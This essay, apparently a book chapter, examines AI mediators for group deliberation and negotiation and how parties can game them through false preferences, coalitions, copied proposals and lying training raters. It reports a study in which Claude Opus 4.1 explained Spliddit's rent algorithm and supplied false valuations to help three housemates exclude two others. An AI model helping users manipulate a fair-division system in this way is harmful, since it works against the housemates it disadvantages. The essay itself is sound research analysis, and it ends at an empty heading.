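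Some of these criticisms apply more to the experiments than to the machine. Palomo Hernández concedes, for example, that a group could bring its own questions. The charge that the system is built on a utilitarian idea of fairness rests on the 2022 version, which averaged scores, whereas the 2024 version combines rankings. The claim that the machine fails unless it produces an agreement is also overstated, because it always selects a winning statement, however low the ratings, and nobody has to treat that statement as final. The objection that participants are isolated is harder to answer, because none of them has to respond to another's argument.

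Tessler and colleagues defend a more modest goal than consensus, which they call "common ground". In linguistics, the term means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it deeply. A statement of common ground could include points on which the group disagrees as well as points on which it agrees. People might also accept an outcome they dislike if the process was fair. The system's texts are proposals that participants can criticise or reject. However, the developers acknowledge that it may be hard to create trust and empathy through digital deliberation.

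Sætra complained that the experiments measured agreement but not whether people came to respect, trust or understand each other. Participants often said in the developers' surveys that they had learned about other viewpoints, which addresses a small part of this complaint, but it is still unknown how they felt about the people who held those viewpoints.

### A bland text that everyone approves

Both sides of this dispute have trouble with a text that everyone likes because it says almost nothing. Suppose the nine representatives have to divide the water. The first choice of three is a draft that gives most of it to the farmers, three others prefer one that gives most to the town, and the remaining three prefer an even split. A fourth draft, which says only that the river should be used fairly and sustainably, is everyone's second choice.

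The fourth draft beats each of the others by 6 to 3, so the Schulze method elects it, although it is nobody's first choice. All nine representatives might honestly rate it highly. They might do so even after criticising it, because any revision that specified a share would lose the support of those who wanted a different share.

The representatives have found common ground as the developers define it. But their endorsement isn't evidence that they have settled the dispute, because the text leaves the shares undecided. A better statement would be that they agree to divide the water this year and disagree about the shares. The developers' definition allows such a statement, but a system that selects for endorsement won't necessarily choose it.

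The critics' requirements don't solve the problem either, because the representatives could choose their own question, argue face to face for a week, keep the outcome open to challenge, and still sign the bland text. Drafters can use vague wording deliberately to keep talks going, as those at Camp David knew. Someone therefore has to judge what the text would change in practice, separately from how people voted and how they were treated.

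### The Democracy Levels framework

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for decisions about AI itself that can also be used to keep these judgements apart. It separates how much power a democratic process has from how well the process works. Bakker, who worked on the Habermas Machine, and Konya, who worked on the peacebuilders' dialogues, are among the paper's co-authors.

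The six levels of power assume that some authority could otherwise decide alone, so the examples in the table use a hypothetical regional board that controls the water.

| Level | Power of the democratic process | Water example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The board sets the shares |
| L1 | Informs the authority | Residents recommend shares, and the board decides what to do with the advice |
| L2 | Specifies a decision that applies by default | The residents' shares apply unless the board amends or vetoes them under rules set in advance |
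| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The board must apply the shares if that is feasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically and binds | A binding process begins whenever the reservoir falls below half |
| L5 | Also governs how such processes are used | Residents' bodies, which check one another, decide when and how to hold them |

A higher level is not always better, because it may commit everyone to a poor decision. Ovadya and colleagues therefore add a "system card", a structured assessment with 13 dimensions in three groups. Process quality covers representation, information, deliberation, the substance of the decision, robustness to manipulation, and whether outsiders can understand and verify what happened. Delegation covers whether the authority has built the process into its work, can bind itself, and has committed to doing so. Trust covers public awareness, willingness to participate, outside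 accountability, and acceptance of both the process and its decision.

Whoever fills in the card describes the system, assesses it with a list of questions, and then judges the highest level of power it can be trusted with. The bland water text would do badly on substance, where the questions include whether the decision can be implemented directly and whether it deals with the issue. It could still do well on public acceptance, so an organiser who measured only acceptance would miss the problem.

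Power and quality can diverge in real organisations too. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep individual posts. Its rulings are binding, so Ovadya and colleagues place them at L4, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public. The company's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative but only inform its decisions, so they are at L1.

The card has no score or pass mark, so an operator could assess its own system generously. The levels also fit less well when the farmers and the town negotiate as independent parties, because no single authority has power to give away, though most of the questions about quality still apply.

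### Letting participants trace and challenge each clause

Zaghouani's May 2026 proposal would build tracing and contesting into the system. The software first groups contributions by theme, without trying to find a consensus. It then drafts statements, each of which must include at least one minority criticism and a line naming any unresolved conflict of values. People make the final decision.

Endorsement is only one of the things the system would look for in a draft. It would choose the one with the highest value of

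$$\alpha\,\text{Endorsement} + \beta\,\text{Coverage} + \gamma\,\text{Diversity} - \delta\,\text{Erasure}$$

Coverage measures how closely the text reflects each group of opinions, diversity does the same for minority groups, and erasure measures how much of the important criticism is missing. The four weights add up to 1, and facilitators and participants' representatives would agree on limits for them beforehand.

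The choice of weights can decide which text wins. Suppose the bland water text scores 0.9 for endorsement, 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for diversity and 0.6 for erasure, while a specific text scores 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. With equal weights and erasure subtracted, the specific text wins by 0.475 to 0.325. If endorsement gets a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the bland text wins by 0.67 to 0.55.

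The scores may also be misleading, because the system would calculate coverage from text similarity, and a vague clause about sharing water might score as fairly similar to everyone's opinion. The required line about unresolved conflicts addresses blandness more directly, since it would have to state that the representatives disagree about the shares.

The system would trace a clause by looking for contributions with a similar meaning, then rewriting the clause without each likely source. If the clause changes a lot, that contribution probably influenced it. Participants could challenge at least three clauses per round, with a higher limit for people from underrepresented groups, and the system would offer two or three new wordings. If a fifth of active participants objected to a text, the group would have to reconsider it.

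Zaghouani illustrates this with an imaginary discussion of urban transport among 200 people, 12 of whom want better access for disabled passengers. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but not wheelchair-accessible vehicles. One of the 12 challenges the clause and picks a better wording from three alternatives, and the system records the change. This protects a small group, but it lets one person change a text that the 199 others may have been content with, so the final vote is essential. A randomly chosen group of participants would review the text first, and after revisions everyone would vote, with a minimum turnout required.

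Nobody has yet tested the proposal. Zaghouani outlines a trial with about 750 people that would compare human facilitation, an AI mediator without these safeguards, and the full system. One further version would leave out the tracing display and another would leave out the challenges, to show whether each makes a difference. Zaghouani leaves open whether tracing would increase or reduce trust, and warns that people may be less candid if others can link a clause to them.

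### Informed consent and the law

Mediators already have a standard that doesn't depend on ratings. The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, adopted in 2005 by the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution, are based on self-determination. Each party must decide voluntarily and have the information it needs to make choices about both the process and the outcome. Under the standards, mediators also must not undermine self-determination to raise their settlement rate, which is an obvious risk with a system trained to win approval.

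The parties have to consent to the AI as well as to the rest of the process. Tessler and colleagues likewise say that negotiating parties would have to agree beforehand to use it. For that consent to be informed, the farmers and the town would need to know who runs the system, what it does with their confidential point scores, and whether it proposes terms or only passes messages.

The standard requires more than voluntary agreement. A town that accepts 51 points without knowing that a 60/60 deal was possible has consented voluntarily, but its choice was poorly informed. The standard is weak for outsiders, because consent protects only those who are asked for it, so the village downstream gains nothing from both parties signing willingly.

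The EU's AI Act adds duties for some of these systems. Annex III classes AI as high-risk if a judicial authority uses it to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a particular case. The same entry covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, including mediation and arbitration. According to Recital 61, this applies when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. High-risk systems must meet requirements including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

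The Act therefore does not treat every AI mediator as high-risk. A tool that helps a dispute resolution body by assessing the legal strength of each side's case would probably be high-risk if the result were binding. A tool that only looks for trades between water and money probably would not be, even if the parties later signed a contract, because it does not interpret or apply the law. The Act also exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks.

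The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including dispute resolution, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

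## When a party misstates its preferences

An AI mediator learns the parties' preferences mainly from what they tell it, so a party can sometimes get a better deal by lying about its preferences. Misreporting means stating false preferences in order to change the outcome. It takes no technical skill, and the lie can look just like an ordinary bargaining position.

### A profitable lie about water

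Suppose the mediator in the water negotiation picks the deal with the highest Nash product, which is the product of the two sides' gains over their walk-away values. If both sides report their weights honestly, the farmers get all the water and the town gets the whole fund, worth 60 points to each. But the farmers, who value the water at 60 points and the fund at 40, tell the mediator that they value the water at 45 and the fund at 55.

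The mediator still gives them all the water, because they still seem to care more about it, relative to the fund, than the town does. On the false weights, however, the water is worth only 45 to them, so the mediator adds some of the fund. If $f$ is the share of the fund that goes to the farmers, the Nash product is

$$N = (45 + 55f)\times 60(1-f)$$

which is highest when $f$ is one eleventh. The farmers' true score rises from 60 to 63.6, and the town's falls to 54.5. The town would probably sign, since this is more than it would get from an even split or from no deal, so ratification offers little protection.

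A bigger lie pays more, up to a point.

| Weights the farmers report (water/fund) | What the farmers get | Farmers' true score | Town's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 (the truth) | All the water | 60 | 60 |
| 45/55 | All the water, 9% of the fund | 63.6 | 54.5 |
| 41/59 | All the water, 15% of the fund | 66.1 | 50.8 |
| 39/61 | No water, 83% of the fund | 33.3 | 50 |

In the last row, the farmers claim to care even less about water than the town does, so the mediator gives the water to the town. The farmers need to know the town's weights quite precisely to choose the best lie, and a small mistake halves their score.

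The town can lie too. If it mirrors the farmers' first lie and reports 55 for water and 45 for the fund, the mediator gives the water to the town and the fund to the farmers. Each side scores 55 points by its reported weights but only 40 by its true ones, because it has received the item it values less. Each side would prefer to be the only one lying. If the farmers expect the town to lie, they do better by telling the truth, which gives them 54.5 points.

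Lying about a walk-away value can pay even more. A false claim to have the 55-point well would raise the farmers' score to 77.5.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if no party can gain by misreporting its preferences. The Nash product is not strategyproof, and almost no rule for choosing among competing texts is. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a rule that takes a ranking from each voter and returns one winner is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter's first choice always wins. Their theorem assumes that at least three options can win, that voters may rank the options in any order, and that the rule does not use chance.

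Suppose three representatives vote on drafts A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Each draft loses to one of the others by 2 to 1, so a tie-break has to pick the winner. Suppose it picks A, the second representative's last choice. If that representative had reported C, B, A instead, C would have beaten both other drafts by 2 to 1, and the representative prefers C to A. If the tie-break had picked B or C, one of the other representatives could have gained in the same way. So any rule that elects a draft that beats every other draft head to head whenever one exists, as the Schulze method does, will sometimes reward a representative for misstating their preferences.

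The full proof also covers rules that ignore majorities. One version starts with a group of voters who get their way whenever they all agree, such as the whole electorate. It uses circular rankings like the ones above to show that if no voter can ever gain by lying, some smaller part of the group must have the same power. Repeating the argument reduces the group to one person, the dictator.

If an AI mediator chooses one of several drafts and no single party always gets its way, somebody could gain from a false ranking in at least one situation. The theorem doesn't show whether anyone would recognise such a situation, or how common they are, which depends partly on the voting rule. In the first vote among nine representatives, the delegate's mistake of ranking A last changed nothing under the Schulze method but caused a tie under a points rule, and a deliberate lie would have the same effect.

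Some voting rules can be strategyproof when the theorem's assumptions are relaxed. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. The Habermas Machine experiments ended with a vote of this kind, between the first and second winning statements. A vote to accept or reject a deal also has only two options, but a party might still reject a deal it likes if it expects a better offer to follow.

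A mediator can also remove the reason to lie by drawing one representative's ballot at random and adopting its first choice. But in the nine-person vote, this would give C a two-in-nine chance of winning, even though seven representatives rank it last. The randomness in a language model's drafting does not remove the reason to lie. Gibbard later proved that a rule that uses chance is strategyproof only if it amounts to a lottery among rules that each depend on a single voter or have only two possible outcomes.

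### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

When parties bargain over a price, misstating their values can also prevent a sale that would benefit both. Suppose the farmers could sell the town an extra block of water that is worth €50,000 to them and €70,000 to the town, but each side knows only its own figure. If the mediator sets the price halfway between the reported values, the town has a reason to understate its value and the farmers to overstate theirs. If the town reports €56,000 and the farmers report €64,000, the mediator will conclude that no deal is possible, although a sale would have created a gain of €20,000.

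The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no procedure can fully solve this problem under certain conditions. It applies to one buyer and one seller who each know their own value for the item, but know only how likely various values are for the other side. The possible values overlap, so neither can be sure in advance that a sale would benefit both. Both care only about their expected gain, either can walk away, and nobody outside the negotiation adds money. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

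To remove every reason to lie, the price each side faces could not depend on what that side reports. The town would pay the farmers' value of €50,000, the lowest value the town could have reported and still bought the water. The farmers would receive the town's value of €70,000, the highest value they could have reported and still sold it. Somebody else would have to supply the €20,000 difference. Other payment schemes that always lead to the right sales can change who pays what, but on average they also run at a loss.

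Without a subsidy, the mediator has to give up some worthwhile sales. If each side's value is equally likely to be anything from zero to €100,000, the best possible procedure makes a sale only when the buyer's value is at least €25,000 higher than the seller's, so the sale in the example would not go ahead.

An AI mediator that sets prices therefore can't be guaranteed to find every deal that would benefit both sides, however good its questions are. It can do better if one of the conditions does not hold. A mediator that could check the values independently would not have to rely on what the parties say. If everyone knew that the town valued the water at more than €60,000 and the farmers valued it at less, both sides would accept a fixed price of €60,000. A regional authority might also pay the missing €20,000 to avoid a long dispute.

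### Why a better language model does not remove the problem

Both theorems concern how the parties' reports affect what they get, and a more accurate language model makes outcomes follow those reports more closely. If the farmers falsely write that they would give up some water for more money to repair their pumps, a perfect preference predictor scores drafts higher when they offer the farmers more money from the fund. The farmers then benefit from the lie because the predictor accurately reflects what they wrote.

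Gibbard also proved a more general version of the theorem that covers any form of input, including prose. If at least three outcomes are possible and no party is a dictator, some party will sometimes have no contribution that is best whatever the others do. That party can then benefit from adapting to what it expects from the others.

A mediator could respond by working out how each party would benefit from lying, then treating that party's honest statement as if it had told that lie. Tessler and colleagues mention building an assumption of strategic behaviour into the aggregation step. According to a standard result called the revelation principle, this is possible in theory whenever the mediator can predict how the parties would behave. But the resulting deal is the same one the lies would have produced, so the parties no longer need to lie but still miss the better outcome that honesty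 might have brought.

A model could catch a lie if it had evidence besides the party's own words, such as records of how much water the farmers pump. But the farmers would have to give up some privacy, and past use doesn't reveal how much compensation they would accept to use less.

#### Lies in prose

A useful lie is harder to work out when parties describe their preferences in prose instead of giving point scores. Farmers who know the town's weights can find the best false scores with a little algebra. If they write prose, they have to guess how the model will interpret a phrase like "the fund matters a great deal to us", which drafts it will write, and how the town's contribution will affect the choice. Tessler and colleagues think the complexity of such systems makes the effects of strategic behaviour hard to predict, but they warn that some people may learn to manipulate the result through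 repeated use, even if they don't understand exactly how the system works. A party with access to a similar model could also test hundreds of versions of its statement before the talks, or have an AI delegate do so.

Misstated preferences are also harder to detect in prose. A farmer who writes three paragraphs about broken pumps and one sentence about the orchards may create a false impression without saying anything false. Even a clear contradiction is weak evidence of deception, since people honestly change their minds, and the priorities of Hale and Gratch's sellers shifted during the dispute.

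A party can also misstate its preferences when it critiques a draft. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the minority had more influence on the text after the critiques than before. A participant who was already happy with the draft might therefore gain by complaining about it.

### Parties who refuse every loss

A party can also exploit a mediator without stating a false preference. In *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (2003), Klein, Faratin and colleagues simulated two software agents negotiating which of 100 clauses to include in a contract. The value of each clause depended on which others were included. The mediator started with a random contract and proposed changing one clause. If both agents accepted, the mediator based its next proposal on the new contract. Otherwise, it returned to the last contract both had accepted and tried another change.

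Some agents, called hill-climbers, accepted a change only if it improved their own score. This can leave them stuck, because the way to a much better contract may lead through a slightly worse one. Other agents, called annealers, always accepted improvements but also accepted some losses, with probability

$$P(\text{accept}) = e^{-\Delta U/T}$$

where $\Delta U$ is the size of the loss and $T$ is a "temperature" that starts high and gradually falls. At a temperature of 10, an annealer has a 61% chance of accepting a loss of 5 points. At a temperature of 1, the chance is below 1%.

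The table gives each agent's final score as a share of the best it could have achieved, and the joint score as a share of the best possible total.

| First agent / second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses losses / refuses losses | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Refuses losses / accepts some | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Accepts some / accepts some | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

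An agent does better by refusing losses whatever the other agent does, but if both refuse, each ends up with less than if both had been flexible. This prisoner's dilemma is a harder problem than the lie about water weights, where a party that expected the other to lie would do better by being honest.

#### Spotting the stubborn party

The flexible agent could protect itself if it knew early that the other was refusing every loss. It can't just ask, because a hill-climber has a reason to claim to be flexible. It could watch how often the other agent accepts proposals, but Klein and colleagues found that the difference became clear only after several hundred proposals. By the hundredth proposal, the agents had already settled 40% to 60% of the final joint value. Making the flexible agents more cautious from the start prevented exploitation, but the joint result was only slightly better than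 with two hill-climbers.

#### A flexible mediator

The researchers then let the mediator take the risks by sometimes continuing from a contract that one or both agents had rejected. The probability of this fell over time. The agents could reject every contract that left them worse off, but they also told the mediator whether each vote was strong or weak. A strong vote to accept could override the other agent's weak vote to reject. When both agents voted honestly, the joint score reached about 99% of the maximum.

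The agents had a reason to misreport how strongly they felt. When both were honest, each scored 0.84. An agent that called all its votes strong scored 0.93 against an honest opponent, which scored 0.66. When both exaggerated, each scored 0.81.

Limiting the number of strong votes did not help. A low limit removed useful information, while a higher one let an exaggerator save its strong votes for the end. A running limit on overrides worked better. Neither agent could ever get more than three overrides ahead of the other. With this limit, an honest agent scored 0.81 against an exaggerator's 0.78, because the exaggerator used many of its overrides on changes that brought it little benefit.

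A companion article, *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003), discusses the drawbacks. The parties have to trust a mediator that may ignore their votes and could do so in a way that favours one side. Each simulation also used 2,500 proposals, which might be feasible for AI delegates but not for people voting by hand. A version without a mediator needed only about 200 exchanges. In that version, an agent that overrode the other had to give it a token, and each agent started with two.

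Klein and colleagues tested several patterns of exaggeration, including exaggerating only near the end, and honesty did better each time. They have no proof that it always would. Their simulations also involved only two agents, whose preferences depended on pairs of clauses and were relatively easy to satisfy.

### Medians resist exaggeration

For some simple questions, a strategyproof rule does exist. Suppose five villages propose how many years a water agreement should last, and their answers are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The mean and the median, or middle value, are both 5. If the village that wants 8 years says 18 instead, the mean rises to 7 but the median stays at 5. The village could change the median only by proposing less than 5 years, which would make the agreement shorter.

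The median is strategyproof here as long as each village likes an agreement less the further its length is from the village's preferred length in either direction. This does not contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes that parties can rank the options in any order. Under the condition here, a village that wants 8 years can't prefer 2 years to 5.

The drawback is that the median ignores how strongly people feel. It would still be 5 years even if any agreement shorter than 7 years would ruin the village that asked for 8. Medians also don't help the farmers and the town divide the water, because each side wants as much as it can get and there is no third party whose preference falls between theirs.

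More complicated questions can bring back the incentive to exaggerate. Behrens, Kistner and colleagues (2025), in *How Aggregation Functions in Mass-Deliberation Systems Can Incentivize Extremes*, point out that the median may no longer be strategyproof when a proposal has several parts, such as a location on a map. They also show how a system that displays a few representative opinions during a discussion could reward extreme ones.

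In one example, 27 people say what room temperature they want. Nine want temperatures from 11 to 19°C, nine from 21 to 29°C, and nine from 31 to 39°C. The software chooses three representative temperatures that minimize the sum of the squared distances between each person's choice and the nearest representative, which gives 15, 25 and 35°C. If the person who wants 32°C says 55°C instead, the software gives that extreme view its own representative, and the three temperatures become about 17.9, 32.8 and 55°C. The apparent middle of the group is now 32.8°C, close to the 32°C that person actually wanted.

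Claiming 54°C would have produced 15, 25.6 and 38.3°C, which is less useful to the liar. If the software minimised ordinary distances instead of squared ones, either claim would change the result only to 15, 25 and 36°C. Showing how many people are closest to each representative would also help, because everyone could see that the 55°C figure represented only one person.

Behrens and colleagues suspect that human moderators and language models could create a similar incentive when they give extreme views extra prominence in a summary, but they have not tested whether people would respond to it.

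### Paying for influence

Payments can make honesty the best choice when a median won't work. Suppose draft A is worth €30,000 more than draft B to the farmers, while B is worth €20,000 more than A to the town. A mediator could choose A, which has the higher total value, and charge the farmers €20,000, the amount the town loses by not getting B. Claiming that A is worth €100,000 more wouldn't help the farmers, because they would still get A and pay the same amount. If the town claimed €31,000, it would get B but pay €30,000 for something worth only €20,000 to it.

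If the charge went to the town as compensation, the town would have a reason to overstate its loss. The money therefore has to leave the negotiation, and the two sides together lose €20,000 so that neither gains by misstating its preferences.

Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, adapt the idea to texts that several language models write together. Their main application is advertising. Each advertiser supplies a language model and a bid, and the system writes a joint advertisement one token, or word fragment, at a time. With two advertisers, the probability of each possible next token is

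$$q = \frac{b_1}{b_1+b_2}\,p_1 + \frac{b_2}{b_1+b_2}\,p_2$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the bids, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models give that token. In a demonstration with a fictional airline and a fictional resort, equal bids produced a text that promoted both. As one advertiser's share of the bids grew, the text gradually became an advertisement for that company alone.

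The payments resemble those in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid. An advertiser's payment depends on the bid at which the system would switch to a token the advertiser likes more. This gives advertisers a reason to bid honestly under the formula above. A variant that averages the logarithms of the probabilities also produced readable advertisements, but it lacks the property the payment rule requires.

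In a negotiation, this system would give the party with the larger budget more influence over the wording. That may be acceptable for advertisers, but residents would have good reason to object if a wealthy landowner could buy clauses in a water agreement. The payments also don't ensure that a model reflects the real preferences of the party that supplies it. Dütting and colleagues consider it impractical to manipulate the probabilities one token at a time, but a party might still supply a model that consistently overstated what the party wanted.

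They also describe a follow-up by Soumalias and colleagues. Its system generates several texts with a reference model and gives bidders an incentive to report their preferences truthfully. This design is closer to the Habermas Machine, which also chooses among complete drafts.

### Raters who lie during training

Misreporting can affect a mediator before any negotiation begins. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of outputs, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater who lies about which output they prefer could influence every later negotiation that uses the model.

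*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example, to which I have added labels for clarity. One rater cares only about precise wording, and another only about plain language. The first option scores 0.5 on both qualities, while the second scores 0.75 on precision and 0 on plainness. If both raters are honest, a system that maximises their total satisfaction picks the first option, which totals 1 against 0.75 for the second.

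Now the first rater pretends to dislike plain language as much as they like precision. The first option appears to give this rater 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the option's total falls to 0.5 and the second option wins. The first rater's true satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the honest rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one of the existing methods they examined, a single lying rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. The rater does this by exaggerating a preference about a quality that nobody cares about.

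Making the method strategyproof can also greatly reduce average satisfaction. With $k$ raters, any strategyproof method will, in the worst case, achieve at most $1/k$ of the highest possible average. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one particular rater or choose between two fixed options. In some cases, either approach will serve almost everyone badly.

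The researchers therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It first estimates how much weight each rater gives each quality, with a margin of error. For each quality, it takes the median of these weights, which limits the influence of an extreme claim. It then scores each behaviour using the medians least favourable to it within the margins of error, and chooses the behaviour with the highest score.

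A rater can still gain a little by lying, because the estimates are imperfect. The upper limit on this gain is roughly proportional to

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of qualities, $n$ is the number of comparisons each rater makes, and $\kappa$ is smaller when those comparisons cover the possible behaviours well. Four times as many comparisons would halve the limit.

More raters bring the median closer to the average, which the method is designed to maximise. But the part of the guarantee that allows for estimation errors gets worse in proportion to the number of raters. To keep that part constant when the number of raters doubles, each rater would have to make four times as many comparisons.

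These guarantees also depend on the strong assumptions that a rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known qualities and that the system can adjust each quality independently. Independent adjustment is often impossible in a written agreement, since shortening the text may also make it less complete. The paper's main text contains mathematical proofs and no experiments, so it does not show how well the method would work with real raters.

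### How often people misreport

None of the experiments described so far measured how often people lie to AI mediators about their preferences. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine relies on people to state their views sincerely. They leave to future research how likely people are to misrepresent their views, what a rational strategy would look like, and how to detect insincere contributions. They also ask whether people would still take part in good faith if the outcome had real political consequences.

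Even if nearly everyone was honest in the Habermas Machine experiments, that would be weak evidence that the farmers would be honest in a real water dispute. The participants had little to gain from a particular group statement, while the farmers could gain water or money. Hale and Gratch did offer a bonus, but they calculated it from the same priorities that the mediator saw, so a seller who misstated those priorities would also have changed what earned the bonus.

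An experiment could measure misreporting by assigning people point values, paying them according to those values, and letting them tell the mediator whatever they liked. Researchers could then compare the reported preferences with the assigned ones. They could have participants report in point scores in one version and in prose in another, to see whether they lie less when a profitable lie is harder to calculate.

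## Coalitions, copied proposals and fake participants

In the first vote among the nine representatives, no single supporter of draft B could have changed the result with a false ranking, but all four together could have. Groups can also sway an outcome by submitting copies of a proposal or by posing as more people than they are.

### Four insincere rankings

On honest ballots, A beats B by 5 to 4 and C by 7 to 2, so A wins. B's four supporters honestly rank the drafts B, A, C. If they all report B, C, A instead, C beats A by 6 to 3. A still beats B by 5 to 4, and B still beats C by 7 to 2. The majorities now form a cycle, so the Schulze method compares the strongest paths between drafts.

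| Pair | Strongest path forward | Strongest path back | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A→B: 5 | B→C→A: the smaller of 7 and 6, so 6 | B |
| A and C | A→B→C: the smaller of 5 and 7, so 5 | C→A: 6 | C |
| B and C | B→C: 7 | C→A→B: the smaller of 6 and 5, so 5 | B |

B wins. To plan this, the four must know that A is the leading draft and that B would easily beat C. If A's three supporters had ranked C second instead of B, C would have beaten A 6 to 3 and B 5 to 4, so the four would have elected the draft they like least.

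They also have to stick to the plan and keep it secret. If only three of them lie, A and B tie, and if only two do, A still wins. C's two supporters prefer A to B, so if they heard of the plan, they could rank A first, and A would beat each of the other drafts by 5 to 4. A mediator that consults everyone privately makes such plans harder to carry out, but in real negotiations, delegations often know one another's positions and can talk outside the system.

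With many drafts, it is hard for a coalition to work out by hand which false ballot would help it. For several voting rules, finding one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2013) proves that the Schulze method lacks this protection. If a coalition can make its draft win or tie for first place, it can do so by having every member submit the same ranking, which an algorithm can find quickly. *A Note on the Complexity of Manipulating Weighted Schulze Voting* (2018) gives a fast algorithm for votes with unequal weights, as when delegations vote in proportion to their membership. These calculations assume that the coalition knows how everyone else will vote. An organiser can also use them to work out when enough ballots are in to declare a winner.

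### A chatbot that supplies the false numbers

The website Spliddit divides rent among housemates. Each housemate says how much each room is worth to them, and the algorithm assigns rooms and rents so that nobody would prefer someone else's room at its price. Among such divisions, it picks the one that gives the most to the housemate who gains least. The site's creators assumed that strategic behaviour would matter little in practice because users don't know the details of the algorithm.

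Verma and Unnikrishnan (2025), in *When AI Democratizes Exploitation*, tested that assumption with five imaginary housemates, A to E, sharing a $36 rent. They told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 they knew little about Spliddit and asked how A, B and C could keep D and E out of the three best rooms. The model explained Spliddit's algorithm and supplied false valuations for the coalition to report. The researchers ran four scenarios through Spliddit's demo.

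In the first, A, B and C each claimed that a different one of the best rooms was worth $15 to them, and got those rooms for $9.20 each. In the second, D and E responded by inflating their own valuations, and got back the rooms they would have had if everyone had reported honestly, but at higher rents. In the third, the other four arranged for E to get the best room for $7. In the fourth, D and E pretended to be almost indifferent between the rooms, and each paid $7 instead of $9.20 and $8.20.

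The table shows each housemate's honest valuation of their room minus their rent, because the rooms differ and rents alone don't show who gained.

| Scenario | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| A, B and C exclude D and E | $0.80 | −$0.20 | −$1.20 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| D and E fight back | $1.40 | −$0.60 | $0.40 | $0.40 | −$0.60 |
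| The others subsidise E | $1.00 | $0.00 | −$3.00 | −$2.00 | $3.00 |
| D and E feign indifference | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | −$1.00 | −$3.00 |

In the first scenario, B and C pay more than their rooms are worth to them. Verma and Unnikrishnan also call D and E victims, but their cheaper rooms leave them exactly as well off as before. In the third scenario, the other four housemates lose a total of $7.20 to help E, who gains only $2.20. In the fourth, D and E save on rent but get the two worst rooms, and the honest housemates benefit.

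The study therefore shows that ordinary users can now coordinate false valuations despite the complexity, but it doesn't show that they gained by doing so. The model followed its prompt, which was to keep D and E out of certain rooms. A coalition might do much better if it asked for the largest gain and used a newer model that could run the algorithm and test its own suggestions.

The evidence is also thin. Verma and Unnikrishnan quote one query to one model, constructed the cases themselves, and acknowledge that they studied only one platform. No real housemates took part, so the study can't show whether people would make such a plan or keep to it. B and C would have had good reason to back out. The authors worry that newcomers and people with few contacts would suffer most, since they would find it hardest to form their own coalition.

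### Copied proposals

Some voting rules reward a group for submitting the same proposal twice. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A. The Borda count gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it, so A wins by 3 to 2. If someone adds a copy of B and every voter ranks it just below the original, B wins by 7 to 6.

| Voters | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for the copy |
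|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, copy | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | B, copy, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B now wins by 7 to 6, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. With four copies, B would win even if four of the five voters preferred A. With one copy, the Schulze method still picks A, because A beats both B and the copy by 3 to 2.

Near-identical candidates are rare in political elections, but *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) points out that they are easy to produce, and can cost almost nothing, when the candidates are AI outputs. Copies could also enter Habermolt, because Low and colleagues let its delegates both write and rank the candidate statements.

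#### Copies that are not quite copies

The Schulze method's protection covers only clones, which are drafts that every voter ranks next to each other. Their wording doesn't matter. A and B are clones on the nine representatives' honest ballots, however different their texts are. Two drafts that differ by one word are not clones if even one voter ranks another draft between them.

*Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) measures how close two options are to being clones in two ways, by the share of voters who do not rank them side by side and by the average number of options voters put between them. With four or more options, the Schulze method and the two other well-known clone-proof rules lose their guarantee as soon as either measure rises above zero. Near-clones were less of a problem in data from Scottish local elections, small deliberation experiments and figure skating,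 where removing one of two similar options was less likely to change the winner the closer the pair was to being clones.

People may also fail to see that copies are harmless and submit them anyway. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) looks for rules that let people see this from the way votes are counted. The Schulze method doesn't qualify because its count has no natural rounds, while rules that eliminate or lock in options one round at a time can.

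#### When ignoring copies is a mistake

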